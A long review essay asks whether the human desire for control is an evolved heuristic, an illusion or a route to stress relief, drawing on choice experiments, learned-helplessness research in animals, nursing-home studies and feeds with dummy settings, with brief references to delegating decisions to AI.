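# The Desire for Control as an Evolved Heuristic or Illusion

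## What the argument claims and what it must show

The desire for control is the wish to decide or act for oneself, as distinct from the wish for a good outcome. Deciding for oneself usually serves both wishes, because people tend to know their own circumstances best. But many people still want to decide when someone else would decide better. Psychologists have looked for the origins of this wish in animals, infants and the brain, and economists have measured how much money people will give up to satisfy it. Philosophers have asked whether a desire loses authority once the person who has it learns where it came from. According to one argument, the desire for control does lose authority, because it is an evolved rule of thumb, the product of an illusion, or a way of getting relief from stress, and so control is not good in itself.

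Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, ran an experiment that clearly shows the desire for control. A participant sees two coloured shapes on a screen, one of which will win her £10 and the other nothing. She has had 120 practice rounds in which to look for a rule, but the outcomes are random, so she will be right half the time. She can pick a shape herself or let a computer algorithm pick, and the screen shows the algorithm's success rate and fee. She picks for herself, even though her own pick is worth £5 on average and a free algorithm with a 90 per cent success rate would be worth £9.

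Fifty people completed the experiment. When the algorithm's offer was worth more than their own guess, they still kept the pick 47 per cent of the time. When keeping the pick paid more, they handed it over only about 5 per cent of the time. The figures were almost the same in a separate block where a wrong pick cost £10 and a right one cost nothing.

The participant may have thought she had spotted a pattern, or liked feeling in charge, or wanted the pick to be hers and thought that was worth the money. Her behaviour looks the same in each case, but the argument against her depends on which reason she had.

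### Having control, feeling in control and wanting it

Actual control is the degree to which a person's actions change what happens. Psychologists often measure it as P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action). If the difference is zero, the person has no control over the outcome. Perceived control is a person's belief or feeling that their actions change what happens, whether or not they do. A toddler with a toy steering wheel in the back seat has a good deal of perceived control over the car but no actual control. If exercise would affect a patient's recovery but she thinks nothing she does will, she has actual control but no perceived control.

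Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, used the distinction between actual and perceived control to organise a literature with more than 100 terms for control and related concepts. The distinction matters because perceived control predicts people's decisions and behaviour better than actual control does, as Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*. People who feel in control act even when acting is useless, and people who feel they have lost control become helpless even when acting would work.

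Wanting control is also different from believing one has it. A prisoner may want control while knowing he has none, and a newly promoted manager may not want the considerable control she knows she has. *Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010), the fullest statement of the evolutionary case, makes the same distinction. But much of the evidence it reviews concerns the benefits of feeling in control, and inferring a desire for control from those benefits requires a further step.

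In the shapes experiment, picking a shape gave the participant no control over winning, since both shapes were equally likely to win. Delegating the pick did change her chances, and someone who cared only about influencing the result would have delegated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, if her goal was to win money, she would have gained control by giving the pick away. She kept the pick, and the desire for control is a desire to make such decisions oneself.

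A refusal to delegate is weak evidence of a desire for control when the person may doubt the delegate's ability. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three with help from an AI model. When asked which form of help they would choose for another game, 44 per cent preferred an adviser they could overrule and 19 per cent preferred a delegate that acted without asking. Groups with access to the delegate seemed to do better than groups without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played, so a preference for the adviser could be ordinary caution. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found both motives in a survey of 289 American adults about tasks they might give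 to an AI agent. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, and less if they worried about losing personal fulfilment. The shapes experiment is better suited to isolating the wish to decide, because its participants could see the algorithm's success rate on the screen.

### Means and ends

Something has instrumental value for a person if she values it for what it brings about, and terminal value if she values it for its own sake. The same thing can have both kinds of value. A rough test for terminal value is to hold the consequences fixed and ask whether she still cares. People wouldn't want a dentist's appointment that did nothing for their teeth, but most would want a friend's company even if nothing else came of it.

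Control is hard to test in this way because it brings other benefits, such as results that fit the person better, practice at deciding and a feeling of calm, which remain even when an experimenter accounts for the money. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call what they found an intrinsic value of choice, but they also suppose that participants gave up the money "presumably for psychological gains". If so, choice is to that extent a means to those gains. A further problem is that experiments bear on what people value for its own sake, while the sceptical argument is meant to reach a conclusion about what is worth valuing for its own sake.

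Anyone who acts on another person's behalf can serve that person badly by mixing up means and ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which a reward function, the score an AI system learns to maximise, slightly conflates a person's instrumental goals with her terminal ones. The system that maximises this score does badly when judged by her terminal goals.

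An AI assistant that makes better decisions than its user still needs to know what she would lose if it decided for her, apart from any competitive disadvantage of leaving the decision with her. Good enough results might make up for the whole loss if control is only a means, but if control is an end in itself, she would lose something however good the results were.

### Origin, illusion and substitution

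The sceptical argument draws on three claims that writers often treat as one. The origin claim is that the desire for control exists because, in the conditions in which humans and their ancestors evolved, creatures that liked to act for themselves usually survived and reproduced better than those that did not. Leotti and colleagues argue that the desire is innate. They point out that animals as well as people prefer having a choice, that captive animals with little choice show signs of stress, and that four-month-old infants become upset when a reward they had been producing starts to arrive regardless of what they do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that valuing choice works as "a kind of heuristic", because people who obtain a reward by their own action learn how to get it again, and because what people choose for themselves tends to suit them.

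To support the origin claim, the evidence has to show that the desire for control appears before anyone could have taught it, that related species share it, and that acting on it was once beneficial. The infant evidence is weaker support than it seems. Four months is long enough for infants to learn that their own movements bring good things, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a frequent association between choosing and reward may have made choosing itself rewarding. A desire that each person learns in infancy has a different origin from one that evolved by natural selection, although both began as means to other ends.

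Even if the origin claim is true, very little follows from it alone. Selection favours a trait for its effects on reproduction, but the trait may be a desire for something for its own sake. Parental love, for example, helped children to survive, but parents do not love their children as a means to having descendants. The origin claim does give a reason to expect the wish for control to persist sometimes where it no longer helps, as it did with the shapes.

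The illusion claim is that people want to decide because they mistakenly think their deciding improves the result. Evidence that people overestimate their influence cannot establish this by itself, since a person may overestimate her influence but want to decide for some other reason. The evidence must also show that the desire to decide weakens when the belief weakens.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues come close to testing this. They asked participants how often they had picked the right shape, and the average answer was 57 per cent, against a true rate of 50 per cent. They also estimated how good the algorithm's offer had to be before a participant was as likely to accept it as to refuse. In rounds with a possible gain, this was £8.15, or £3.15 more than the participant's own pick was worth. When they replaced the true success rate with each participant's own estimate, this premium fell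 to £2.50, so overconfidence accounts for about a fifth of it. The correction is rough because it relies on a single estimate that participants gave at the end, which would miss a strong hunch about a particular pair of shapes. It also adjusts for the false belief without removing it. The rest of the premium may not all come from a love of choosing, since the experimenters mention that people may find the results of delegating harder to judge, and dislike that.

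A desire that rested entirely on a false belief would lose its point once the belief was gone. A man running for a train stops when he learns that the company has cancelled it, and he gives up nothing of value by stopping. Showing that the desire for control rests on a false belief would undermine it more than showing that it evolved, but only to the extent that the desire depends on that belief.

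The substitution claim is that people really want the relief of feeling in control, and that control itself is the usual way to get it. The natural place to look for support is in cases where people feel in control but are not. Leotti and colleagues report that control helps people bear pain and unpleasant noise, and that these benefits can appear even when the control is not real, or when a person could use it but never does.

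Such cases show that feeling in control is enough to bring relief, but not that relief is what people want. A mother who hears, falsely, that her son's ship has reached port feels the same relief that true news would bring, but she still wants him to be safe. A better test would be to relieve people in some other way, such as with a calming drug, and see whether they stopped caring who decided. If they did, control would have only instrumental value for them, and anything equally soothing could replace it without loss.

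A reader can accept the origin claim and reject the other two. The illusion and substitution claims are also in tension, because on the first, people want to decide in the mistaken hope of a better result, while on the second, they want to decide in order to feel calm. A person can have both motives at once, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### What a debunking argument can establish

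A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief or desire loses its authority because of how it came about. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce, whose argument Sinclair quotes and criticises in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. A woman believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that someone once slipped her a pill that makes people believe this. Joyce concludes that the discovery does not show her belief to be false but does put it "on the dubious list". Although her belief is true, she should not rely on it until she has checked a history book.

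Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, tell a similar story about a pill and baobab trees. They class the discovery as an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes someone's grounds for a belief without showing the belief to be false. A reliable history in which Napoleon won would instead be a rebutting defeater, because it would count directly against what she believes. She should think that Napoleon won if her belief is rebutted, but suspend judgement and look for other evidence if it is only undercut.

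Dale and Saad describe the evolutionary version of the argument as combining a causal claim with an epistemic one. The causal claim is that natural selection did much to shape a value, and the epistemic claim is that natural selection does not track the truth about what is valuable. The argument needs both. Sinclair compares moral judgements with beliefs about boulders. The capacity to form beliefs about boulders also evolved, but plausibly in part because it registered where the boulders were, so its evolutionary history is no reason to doubt those beliefs.

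An explanation of a belief also does not undermine it merely by leaving out the fact believed. In another of Sinclair's examples, Jo thinks that some water has turned to ice in her pipes, and the explanation of why she thinks so mentions only frozen H2O. Her belief is still justified, since water is H2O. A defender of control could similarly reply that the features that make it good to decide for oneself are among those that led selection to favour the wish to do so. If so, the wish's evolutionary history is relevant to whether deciding for oneself is good. Philosophers disagree about how far such replies succeed against Sharon Street's argument about values in general or the debunking arguments about well-being that Guy Kahane has examined.

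Moving from Napoleon to control raises another complication, because a desire is not a belief. Wanting to pick one's own shape is neither true nor false, so the fact that a pill caused the wish would not remove any grounds for it. The debunker has to find a belief that goes with the wish, such as the belief that deciding for oneself gets better results. Where the illusion claim holds, it shows that belief to be false without relying on an evolutionary explanation.

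The other candidate is the belief that deciding for oneself is good in itself. Counting wins and losses can't test this belief, so the debunker turns to the origin claim. That claim can at most undercut the belief, by removing the support that a strong wish to decide seemed to give it. The debunker needs a further argument to conclude that control is not good in itself. The substitution claim bears on neither belief. It concerns what the wish is for, and if it is true, people never wanted control as an end.

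## Shocked dogs and rats, and control as protection against stress

Much of the evidence that control brings relief comes from experiments in which researchers gave animals electric shocks. An animal that can stop a shock usually receives shorter shocks, which may be the only reason it copes better than one that can't. To rule this out, researchers use three groups. An animal in the first group can end each shock by, for example, pressing a panel. An animal in the second, "yoked" group receives shocks of the same length but can't affect them. Animals in the third group receive no shocks at this stage. Any later difference between the first two groups should come from control, and the third group provides a baseline for both.

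Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, used this design with 24 dogs, eight in each group. They strapped the dogs in the first two groups into a hammock and gave them 64 shocks through the hind feet. Dogs in the first group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads, and otherwise it lasted 30 seconds. The yoked dogs had panels too, but pressing them did nothing, and these dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. Each shock to the yoked dogs lasted as long as the first group's average for that trial. In later versions of the design, each yoked animal is matched to its own partner instead.

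The next day every dog went into a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began, which the dog could escape by jumping to the other side. Over ten trials, the yoked dogs failed to escape 7.25 times on average, compared with 2.63 for the dogs that had been able to control their earlier shocks and 2.25 for those that had received none. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials, compared with one of the unshocked dogs and none of those that had had control. A week later Seligman and Maier tested the six again, and five failed every time.

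They proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that a shock was just as likely to stop whether they acted or not, and that the dogs had no reason to try in the box because they expected the same there. This was the original theory of learned helplessness, the name psychologists still use for passivity and distress after harm that an animal or person could not stop. Maier and Seligman later reviewed effects on motivation, thought and emotion in *Learned Helplessness* (1976).

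In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they received any inescapable shocks in the hammock. When they returned to the box on the third day, they escaped about as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the hammock. To check that control had made the difference, the experimenters ran another nine dogs whose first shocks in the box stopped regardless of what they did. This experience did not protect them from the effects of the hammock shocks. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) found that helpless dogs improved after experimenters repeatedly forced them to make the movement that ended the shock.

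### Ulcers in rats and monkeys

Weiss (1972), in *Psychological Factors in Stress and Disease*, used the same design to study stomach ulcers in rats. Macmillan's *Health consequences of a loss of control*, a textbook illustration of the design, shows three rats. The first can switch off a shock to its tail by turning a wheel, the second receives the same shocks but cannot control them, and the third receives none. The rat with control was no more likely to develop ulcers than the unshocked rat, but the rat that was shocked without control was more likely to. Weiss concluded that psychological factors were the main cause of the ulcers.

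An earlier and more famous experiment had suggested the opposite. Brady, Porter and colleagues (1958) put monkeys in pairs in *Avoidance Behavior and the Development of Duodenal Ulcers*. One monkey could press a lever to prevent shocks to both of them, and its partner could do nothing. The monkeys with the lever developed ulcers and their partners did not. Brady (1958) brought the work to a wide audience in *Ulcers in "Executive" Monkeys*, and the result seemed to show that being in charge is bad for one's health.

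The experiment was flawed because the experimenters gave the lever to the monkeys that responded fastest instead of assigning it at random. Those monkeys may have been more anxious, and so more prone to ulcers in either role. Other researchers, including Weiss, could not replicate the result. Control may still sometimes be a burden, since a monkey that has to keep pressing a lever has a harder job than a rat that turns a wheel when a shock begins. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the job from that of the monkey's temperament.

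The dog experiment had a smaller problem of the same kind. Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs that failed to learn to press the panel, so the remaining dogs in the group with control could have been better learners than the dogs in the other groups. They tested one of the two in the box two days later, and it escaped normally. The other was too ill to test.

Fighting, like control, can protect a rat's stomach during shocks. Weiss, Pohorecky and Salman (1976), in *Attenuation of gastric lesions by psychological aspect of aggression in rats*, compared rats that received shocks alone with rats that received the same shocks together and fought. The rats that fought had less stomach damage, even when a barrier kept them from touching each other. Fighting could not stop the shocks, so these rats gained some of the protection that control gives without having control.

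### The reversal of the theory

The dogs with control did about as well as the unshocked dogs, while the yoked dogs did much worse. A natural explanation is that only the yoked dogs had learned something harmful. Another is that prolonged shocks make any animal passive unless it learns that it has control.

Half a century after the first experiments, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* that the second explanation was right and that their original theory "got it backwards". Passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged harm, and what an animal learns is that it has control. They changed their minds because of research on rats' brains, which *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes in detail.

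The research centres on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. About a third of its cells release serotonin, a chemical messenger that increases fear in one connected region and inhibits escape in another. Identical shocks activate these cells strongly only when the rat cannot control them. Destroying the nucleus prevents the later passivity, and activating the serotonin cells with drugs produces it without any shock.

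The nucleus is too small, and lacks the inputs, to detect whether turning a wheel stopped a shock. Detecting this seems to depend on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The cortex sends signals that excite inhibitory cells in the nucleus, which quieten the serotonin cells. It sends these signals only when the rat has control, whereas the signals that excite the nucleus during a shock are equally strong either way. This is what one would expect if harm produces passivity by default and control suppresses it.

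Researchers then silenced the cortex in rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. These rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, and turning it still stopped the shocks, but afterwards they were as bad at escaping in a new box as rats that had never had control. Silencing the cortex made no difference to yoked or unshocked rats. When researchers instead used a drug to activate the cortex in yoked rats, those rats later escaped well, although their wheels had done nothing. Actual control was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to protect a rat.

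Baratta and colleagues report that control protects rats from stress only if they learn to turn the wheel in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. Unlike habit, goal-directed behaviour depends on whether turning the wheel makes a difference. Blocking a type of receptor in a brain region needed for goal-directed learning removed the protection in male rats, though they still turned the wheel as well as before. Female rats, which researchers had rarely tested until recently, learned to turn the wheel as well as males but mostly out of habit, and control did not protect them. After a drug shifted them towards goal-directed learning, control protected them too.

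In male rats, the protection lasts and carries over to other kinds of harm. Rats that had control over shocks in adolescence coped better with inescapable shocks 56 days later. In another experiment, control over shocks protected rats from the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, even though the defeat took place on a different floor with different experimenters.

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, argues that the evidence for the reversal is still insufficient. One difficulty is how long the passivity lasts. After one session of inescapable shocks, the serotonin cells stay oversensitive for a few days, which matches the two or three days that animals usually stay passive. But Seligman and Groves (1970), in *Nontransient learned helplessness*, found that dogs given several spaced sessions still failed to escape a week later. They took this as evidence against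 a passing state of stress. Repeated shocks may keep the cells oversensitive for longer, or the dogs may have learned that they were helpless after all. An animal could start out passive by default and also learn from experience that trying is useless. Seligman and Groves also found that beagles raised in cages were more susceptible than mongrels of unknown history. This fits the newer theory well if the mongrels had more chances to learn that they could control things.

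### Control over shocks and later stress in people

Psychologists soon tried the design on people. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that inescapable noise and insoluble problems both made people worse at escaping noise and at solving anagrams afterwards. Brain imaging studies, including *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* (2021) and *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* (2021), have since pointed to some of the same regions as in rats. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a review from 2025, links perceived control to activity in prefrontal regions that help inhibit the dorsal raphe nucleus.

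The effects on how people feel are less consistent. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, gave shocks and bursts of noise to 130 people and neither to another 38. Fifty of the 130 could cut the shocks and noise short by learning which key went with which shape on a screen. The other 80 had the same instructions, but their keys did nothing. The people with control felt less helpless than those without it, but their anxiety and depression rose about as much. Control reduced other negative feelings only in women, the reverse of the sex difference in rats. This finding changed when the researchers included outliers in the analysis.

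People's sense of control did not always match the control they had. The researchers sorted people by how their sense of control developed during the task, and 31 of the 52 who reported a steady, medium level of control had none. People with a low sense of control reported a larger rise in depression, even after the researchers accounted for who had actual control. This doesn't show that feeling in control protected the others, because the researchers didn't assign people to feel in control, and those who were already more upset may have given lower ratings. The low group also received slightly more shock and noise. The researchers tried to raise some people's confidence directly by telling them that they coped better than 90 per cent of others, but this had no effect.

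In the second of two studies in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026) assigned 201 people to a game meant to give them an experience of control and 94 others to relaxing videos. The players had to stop a spinning wheel at the right place, on settings that made this easy to control. The experimenters then told everyone to expect another task, which for some was a standard test of social stress. Stress ratings rose by 12.8 points among the players and by 20.6 among those who had watched the videos. Stress also fell more among the players when the experimenters revealed that there would be no further task.

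This is a stronger causal result than a correlation, but unlike the animal experiments, the study had no yoked group, whose members would have won as often as the players without affecting the wheel. The players were active and successful as well as in control, and they could win or keep money by playing well. In other analyses, Fielder and colleagues found that feeling in control went with lower stress even after accounting for how often people won. But they acknowledge that they could not tell whether actual or perceived control protected people.

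### Relief and the desire for control

These animal experiments do not support the illusion claim, that people want to decide because they overestimate their influence. The dogs that pressed the panel were right to act as if it worked. The passive dogs underestimated their influence and did not try to escape the second set of shocks, though they could have.

The evidence better supports the substitution claim, that people really want relief and use control to get it. A drug that activated the cortex protected rats without giving them control, and fighting gave them some protection too. Baratta and colleagues report that a single dose of ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves depression, protected rats from the effects of inescapable shocks a month later. If control matters only because it protects against stress, these could replace it.

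But control does not reduce every effect of stress. Rats release the same stress hormones and lose just as much of their taste for sugar whether or not they can stop the shocks. The people in the experiment by Meier and colleagues found the shocks and noise about as unpleasant with control as without it. Control also seems to make male rats more persistent, which relief from stress alone would not explain. When rats later competed for a warm spot on a cold floor, males that had controlled their shocks held it for longer than rats that had received no shocks.

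None of these experiments tests whether an animal wants control for anything more than relief. A researcher could adapt the calming-drug test by letting a rat choose between a cage with a working wheel and a cage where the shocks were just as short and a drug gave the same protection. If the rat still preferred the wheel after long experience of both cages, it must want something more than relief.

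The experiments fit the origin claim more easily. Control works as a safety signal, because an animal that has learned it can stop one harm has some reason to try to stop the next. Struggling uses energy and is worthwhile only if it might succeed, so natural selection could well have favoured brains that register control and keep animals active when they have it. Control would then be a means to survival, but the desire for it need not have evolved too, since an animal could inherit the brain circuit and still have to learn the desire, as infants may do.

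## Noise buttons, nursing homes and dummy settings as tests of felt control

A drug that activates a rat's cortex can protect the rat from the effects of shocks it cannot stop, but nobody knows what the rat feels. People can report whether they feel in control, and experimenters can lead them to feel in control when they are not. If the feeling brings the same relief whether or not the control is real, that gives the substitution claim some support, because people could then get the benefit of control without having it.

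A good test would put three groups through the same unpleasant event. One group can change the event and knows it, one cannot change it but thinks it can, and one cannot change it and knows that. The most famous studies of felt control leave out the group that wrongly thinks it has control.

### A switch that people did not press

Around 1970, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer studied how city noise affects people. They summarised about two dozen experiments in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Proceedings of the International Congress on Noise as a Public Health Problem* (1973). They used a tape that combined people speaking Spanish and Armenian with the sounds of a typewriter, a desk calculator and a duplicating machine. They played it in bursts over 24 minutes, at up to 108 decibels.

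People adapted to the noise quickly. Their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose at the first bursts and then settled. On the first part of a number-comparison test, they averaged 3.28 errors in loud noise, 3.30 in soft noise and 2.80 in silence.

The harm appeared after the noise stopped. People who had heard it found fewer mistakes when proofreading and gave up sooner on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. Predictability mattered more than loudness. People who had heard soft noise at unpredictable times gave up sooner than those who had heard loud noise at predictable times.

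Glass and Singer then gave some participants a switch that would end the noise, but asked them to avoid using it if they could. The participants left the switch alone, and later persisted with the puzzles for much longer than people who had heard the same noise without a switch. Glass and Singer concluded that "merely perceiving control" had been enough to produce this effect.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment does. People with a working switch can control the noise even if they never press it, just as a driver can slow down even while her foot is off the brake. The experiment shows that people can benefit from control without using it, but it did not test the feeling of control in people who had no actual control.

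The participants had also agreed to a request not to press the switch, so they may have felt that they were enduring the noise by choice. That feeling could have helped them as much as the switch did. Persistence with an impossible puzzle also measures motivation rather than calm. Glass and Singer drew on the original theory of learned helplessness and thought that people without a switch felt helpless and so stopped trying. But the reversed theory also predicts that a sense of control keeps people trying.

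Geer, Davison and Gatchel (1970) came closer to a proper test in *Reduction of Stress in Humans Through Nonveridical Perceived Control of Aversive Stimulation*. They gave people a series of six-second electric shocks and asked them to press a switch as each one began. They then told half of them that pressing fast enough would halve the length of the next shocks, and the other half only that the next shocks would be shorter. Everyone then received three-second shocks, however fast they pressed. The people who believed their speed made the difference showed less arousal, measured by skin conductance. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* reviews this and similar experiments, in which people who felt in control were less aroused and anxious while they waited for shocks, loud tones or disturbing pictures.

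So a false belief in control can bring some relief, but control, real or imagined, does not relieve everything. In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, 10 healthy volunteers listened to 100-decibel noise on two separate days, once with control over it and once without. Without control, they felt more helpless, tense and depressed, and their bodies produced more of a stress hormone. But in *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans*, an experiment with nearly 100 people, those who could end the unpleasant stimulation felt more in control than a yoked group who could not, yet rated it just as unpleasant.

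In 1979 the psychologist Suzanne Miller proposed the minimax hypothesis, which could explain why a switch helps even when it goes unused. Under this hypothesis, control reduces stress because it guarantees an upper limit on how bad things can get. Someone with a switch knows that she will never have to bear more noise than she can stand. On this view people want control for safety, so a switch held by a reliable friend should be nearly as soothing as their own.

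The minimax hypothesis explains the noise experiments well, but it can't fully explain the desire for control. The people who kept picking shapes themselves when an algorithm would have lost them less money did not act as if they wanted a guarantee.

### Plants, films and visits in nursing homes

The noise experiments lasted less than an hour. The best-known attempt to show that control has lasting benefits took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Langer and Rodin, who reported the study in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make. They chose two floors with similar residents, and the home's administrator held a meeting on each.

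She told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could arrange their rooms as they liked and decide how to spend their time, and it was up to them to say what they wanted changed. She offered each of them a plant to choose and look after, and let them pick which of two nights to watch a film. She told residents on the second floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. A nurse gave each resident a plant and watered it, and the staff decided which night each resident would see the film.

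Three weeks later, nurses who did not know the purpose of the experiment rated 93 per cent of the fourth-floor residents they assessed as improved, compared with 21 per cent on the second floor. Fourth-floor residents also reported greater well-being and took part in more activities.

These differences are very large for one talk and a plant, and the design calls for some caution. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, Langer and Rodin randomly assigned the messages to floors, not to individual residents. With only one floor for each message, a new nurse or a flu outbreak on one floor could look like an effect of the talk. The database also records only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent.

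When Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents in the fourth-floor group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second-floor group. They first reported this difference as clearly significant, but in 1978 they corrected a calculation error, and the difference no longer met the usual 5 per cent threshold. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. Even this p-value is too low, because it treats the residents as independent when they shared a floor and its staff. Leotti and colleagues cite the study as showing that a single opportunity to choose influenced how long residents lived, but the corrected figures do not support a claim that strong.

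The study is also weak evidence about felt control itself. The fourth-floor residents chose their plants and their film night, so they had more actual control as well as a stronger sense of it, and they also had something to look after. Later researchers kept this combination of control and caretaking. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes an experiment in which one group of nursing-home residents heard a message about making their own decisions and got a bird feeder to look after, while another heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility. Any difference between those two groups could be due to the bird feeder rather than the message.

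Researchers in south-west England gave 27 residents on one floor of a new care facility a say in its décor, and left residents on another floor out of the decisions. The residents who took part came to identify more with the staff and their fellow residents. This suggests that such decisions might also help because people who decide things together get to know each other.

In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*, Schulz (1976) separated the effect of control from the effects of predictability and of having visitors. He arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home over two months. One group of residents decided when the visits would happen and how long they would last. A second group received visits on the same pattern and knew when to expect them, but had no say. A third group received the same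 visits unannounced, and a fourth had no visits. Each group had about ten of the 40 residents.

The residents who controlled their visits and those who only knew when their visitor was coming did about equally well on measures of health and well-being, and both groups did better than residents who had unannounced visits or none. A laboratory experiment that separately varied control over a loud noise and its predictability had a similar result. Control or predictability alone was enough to prevent the usual drop in performance after the noise, although lacking control did more harm than lacking predictability.

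This challenges the view that the benefits of control are unique to it. Control usually brings predictability, since a person who decides when a visitor comes also knows when to expect the visit. If predictability produces most of the benefit, a timetable could give people in institutions much of what control gives them.

In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for up to three and a half years after the visits ended. The two groups that had benefited lost their advantage as their health and zest for life declined, while the residents who had received unannounced visits or none stayed about the same.

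Leotti and colleagues report that once people have control over something unpleasant, taking it away makes them more afraid and work harder to get it back. That might explain the decline of the residents who had decided on their visits, but the other group that declined had never had control. Both groups had lost a visitor they could count on, which seems a better explanation. It may also explain why the benefits lasted longer in Langer and Rodin's study, where the administrator encouraged residents to go on deciding things and nobody took their plants away. But with about ten people in each group, a few serious illnesses could have changed the pattern Schulz and Hanusa saw.

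### Perceived control and health in large populations

Larger studies have followed thousands of people for years but did not give any of them more control. *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997) covered 10,308 British civil servants. People who reported little control over their work on two occasions, three years apart, had nearly twice the odds of later heart disease as people who reported a lot both times. Job grade and standard risk factors such as smoking did not account for the difference in odds.

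The researchers also asked personnel managers to rate how much control each job allowed, and low control on these ratings predicted heart disease too. This matters for the substitution claim because managers' ratings measure the job, not the worker's feelings about it. If only the feeling mattered, a manager's rating should predict disease only to the extent that it matched how the worker felt. Managers' and workers' ratings tend to agree, so the study can't show that actual control has a separate effect, but it also doesn't support the idea that only the feeling matters.

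Turiano, Chapman and colleagues (2014) followed 6,135 American adults for 14 years. People with a stronger sense of control were less likely to die during that time, but only among those with less education. The paper's title, *Perceived Control Reduces Mortality Risk at Low, Not High, Education Levels*, describes this as an effect of perceived control, which an observational study cannot establish. People who are already ill have good reason to feel less in control. People with little education also differ greatly in how secure their jobs and housing are, and those with more security are right to feel more in control. Their sense of control could therefore predict a longer life because it accurately reflects their circumstances.

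Research on noise outside the laboratory has the same difficulty. *Modeling Evaluations of Low-Level Sounds in Everyday Situations Using Linear Machine Learning* describes a theory that perceived control influences annoyance more than anything except the sound itself, and a study of aircraft noise in which perceived control and the ability to cope were together the most important factors. But people may conclude that they have no control over aircraft noise because they find it unbearable. To show that feeling in control protects people, researchers would have to increase that feeling in randomly chosen participants without changing their real circumstances, then follow them for years. The nursing-home experiments come closest, but they also changed residents' circumstances.

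### Control settings that do nothing

Software can easily give people a feeling of control without actual control. For *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) built a social media feed with settings that were supposed to determine which posts appeared first. The settings worked for some people and changed the feed at random for others. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked.

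People often blamed themselves when the feed did not show what they expected, even if their settings were random. Satisfaction scores do not capture this harm from false control. Someone who thinks her settings work will keep adjusting them and blame herself when they fail, while someone who knows they do nothing can look for another way to get what she wants. Vaccaro and colleagues also asked people about the feeds they used in daily life. The settings on those feeds made little difference to people's satisfaction, and many people relied on their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past posts they did not like.

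More recent experiments have tested whether false beliefs about AI have similar effects. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. The researchers falsely told them in one round that an AI model was correcting their movements, and in another that a sensor under their left hand was adapting the mouse to their heart rate and perspiration. The students expected to do better with the supposed help, but they were no faster or more accurate, and afterwards they did not rate the task as easier or the mouse as more usable.

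Earlier results were mixed. In an experiment that von Felten and colleagues describe, people given sham adaptive AI support still thought after the task that they had performed better, though they had not. These experiments concern help rather than control, since nobody in them had a setting to adjust. But they suggest that dummy settings may satisfy people mainly where they have no good way to check them. Someone who clicks on a target sees at once whether she hit it, which leaves little room for a false belief to affect her judgement, whereas someone who reads a news feed can't see the posts that other settings would have shown.

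Choosing does not always make people happier with the result either. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a large language model and a smaller one that uses less energy. Seeing how much energy each model used raised the odds of choosing the smaller one more than twelvefold. But the people who chose it were less satisfied and thought its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. Because people chose their own model, those who picked the smaller one may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, their beliefs about the model seem to have mattered more than any pleasure in choosing it.

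### Relief from a false belief

Three findings support the substitution claim. People who wrongly think they can shorten a shock are calmer, and people with random settings are as satisfied as people with working ones. Nursing home residents who know when a visitor is coming do about as well as residents who choose the time. If people can get every measurable benefit of control without having it, it seems fair to ask what else they could want from control.

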